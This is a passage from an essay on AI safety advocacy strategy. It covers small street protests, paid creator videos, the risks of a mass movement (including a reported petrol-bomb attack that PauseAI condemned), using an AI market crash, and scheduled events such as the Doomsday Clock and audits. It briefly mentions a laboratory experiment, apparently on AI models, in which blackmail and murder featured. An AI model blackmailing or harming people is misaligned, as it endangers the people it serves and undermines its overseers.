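Large numbers of supporters could give AI safety some of the power it lacks against a rich industry. One pro-AI network of political committees has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety could match such opponents only by joining groups with their own reasons to act, such as workers and parents.

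Street protests have stayed small. A San Francisco march in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, even though the city has a long history of protest. An organiser from PauseAI's American branch said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

Established online creators can reach far more people than advocates' own channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects. The Frame Fellowship, which trained the creators at the Berkeley event, required 60% of their output over eight weeks to be about AI's effects on society.

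These figures count clicks, not new supporters, and competition for clicks rewards exaggeration. One creator's video about a laboratory experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. Murder did feature in the experiment, but titles like this could make later warnings harder to believe.

Leicht, who advised experts to keep quiet after a crash, also opposes a mass movement. He argues that it would take up popular causes, stop focusing on extinction and damage the experts' credibility. The votes on data centers give his argument some support. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that about 33 of some 45 local measures passed in the 2026 midterms, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those voters may be open to AI safety,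 but they could lose interest once the data centers are built elsewhere.

A movement also can't control everyone who joins. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Supporters of a mass movement reply that organised politics gives frightened people a peaceful way to act. They point out that climate activism grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

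Nonviolent disruptive protest can sometimes help moderate groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a researcher from Social Change Lab describes Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests, but her organisation credits them with making home insulation much more prominent, and moderate groups then won policy changes.

The head of PauseAI's British branch takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying with popular support. That campaign began in 1787 and had to keep its supporters for 20 years before it won its first major law in 1807. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years may not have that long, but a lasting membership would be more useful in a quiet period than a large video audience that moved on.

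### Using a market crash

In spring 2025, Remmelt Ellen argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would be the best time to restrict AI companies. The companies would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. He also preferred campaigning then to waiting for a disaster, because many people might die and the surviving companies would have more powerful AI.

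Like Leicht, Ellen expected AI safety experts to lose credibility in a crash. But he wanted donors to fund a separate movement instead of waiting for interest to return. Its experienced organisers could unite artists, religious groups, privacy campaigners and others already angry about AI.

Readers of the post pointed out that large technology companies could buy the failing developers and that people would keep using AI. Computing would also become cheaper, which could help researchers invent better systems. Ellen accepted much of this and agreed that a crash would achieve little without an organised campaign.

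The sell-off of autumn 2026 was only a mild test, since Anthropic still listed its shares during it. A longer crash might weaken the developers much more, but it would also hurt AI safety donors, so any money for Ellen's movement would have to be set aside beforehand.

### Events on a calendar

Some events bring a danger back into the news without a crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Its experts review the clock every year and set the hands closer to midnight when they think humanity is nearer to catastrophe. They now consider AI as well as nuclear war and climate change. They set the clock at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and at less than 90 seconds in 2025 and 2026.

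The Doomsday Clock gives reporters a date and a simple number, so it gets coverage even in quiet years. But public fear of nuclear war has risen and fallen several times since the Clock began, and the MacArthur Foundation still left the field. The Clock can move backwards when the danger falls, which should make it more believable than a warning that only gets worse. Its setting is a judgement, though, and people may stop noticing small changes when it is already so close to midnight.

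The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI safety and is written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Although governments had this evidence, the summit became a low point for political interest in AI safety. The report may still be useful to officials who need a trusted summary when interest returns. Some campaigners find it too cautious. According to the CeSIA post, Connor Leahy criticised an update in October 2025 for leaving out superintelligence and extinction.

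The British safety summit of 2023, a much bigger scheduled event, also did little to increase Google searches about AI regulation, but it led governments to commission Bengio's report. Scheduled events may therefore do more to keep officials working on a problem than to interest the public.

Illinois will require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028. Unlike an open letter or a symbolic clock, an audit can produce new facts about particular companies, and the law requires it even when public attention is low. Most company audits get little coverage unless they find something wrong. Advocates could prepare by learning to read the audits and having a proposal ready for the first serious failure.
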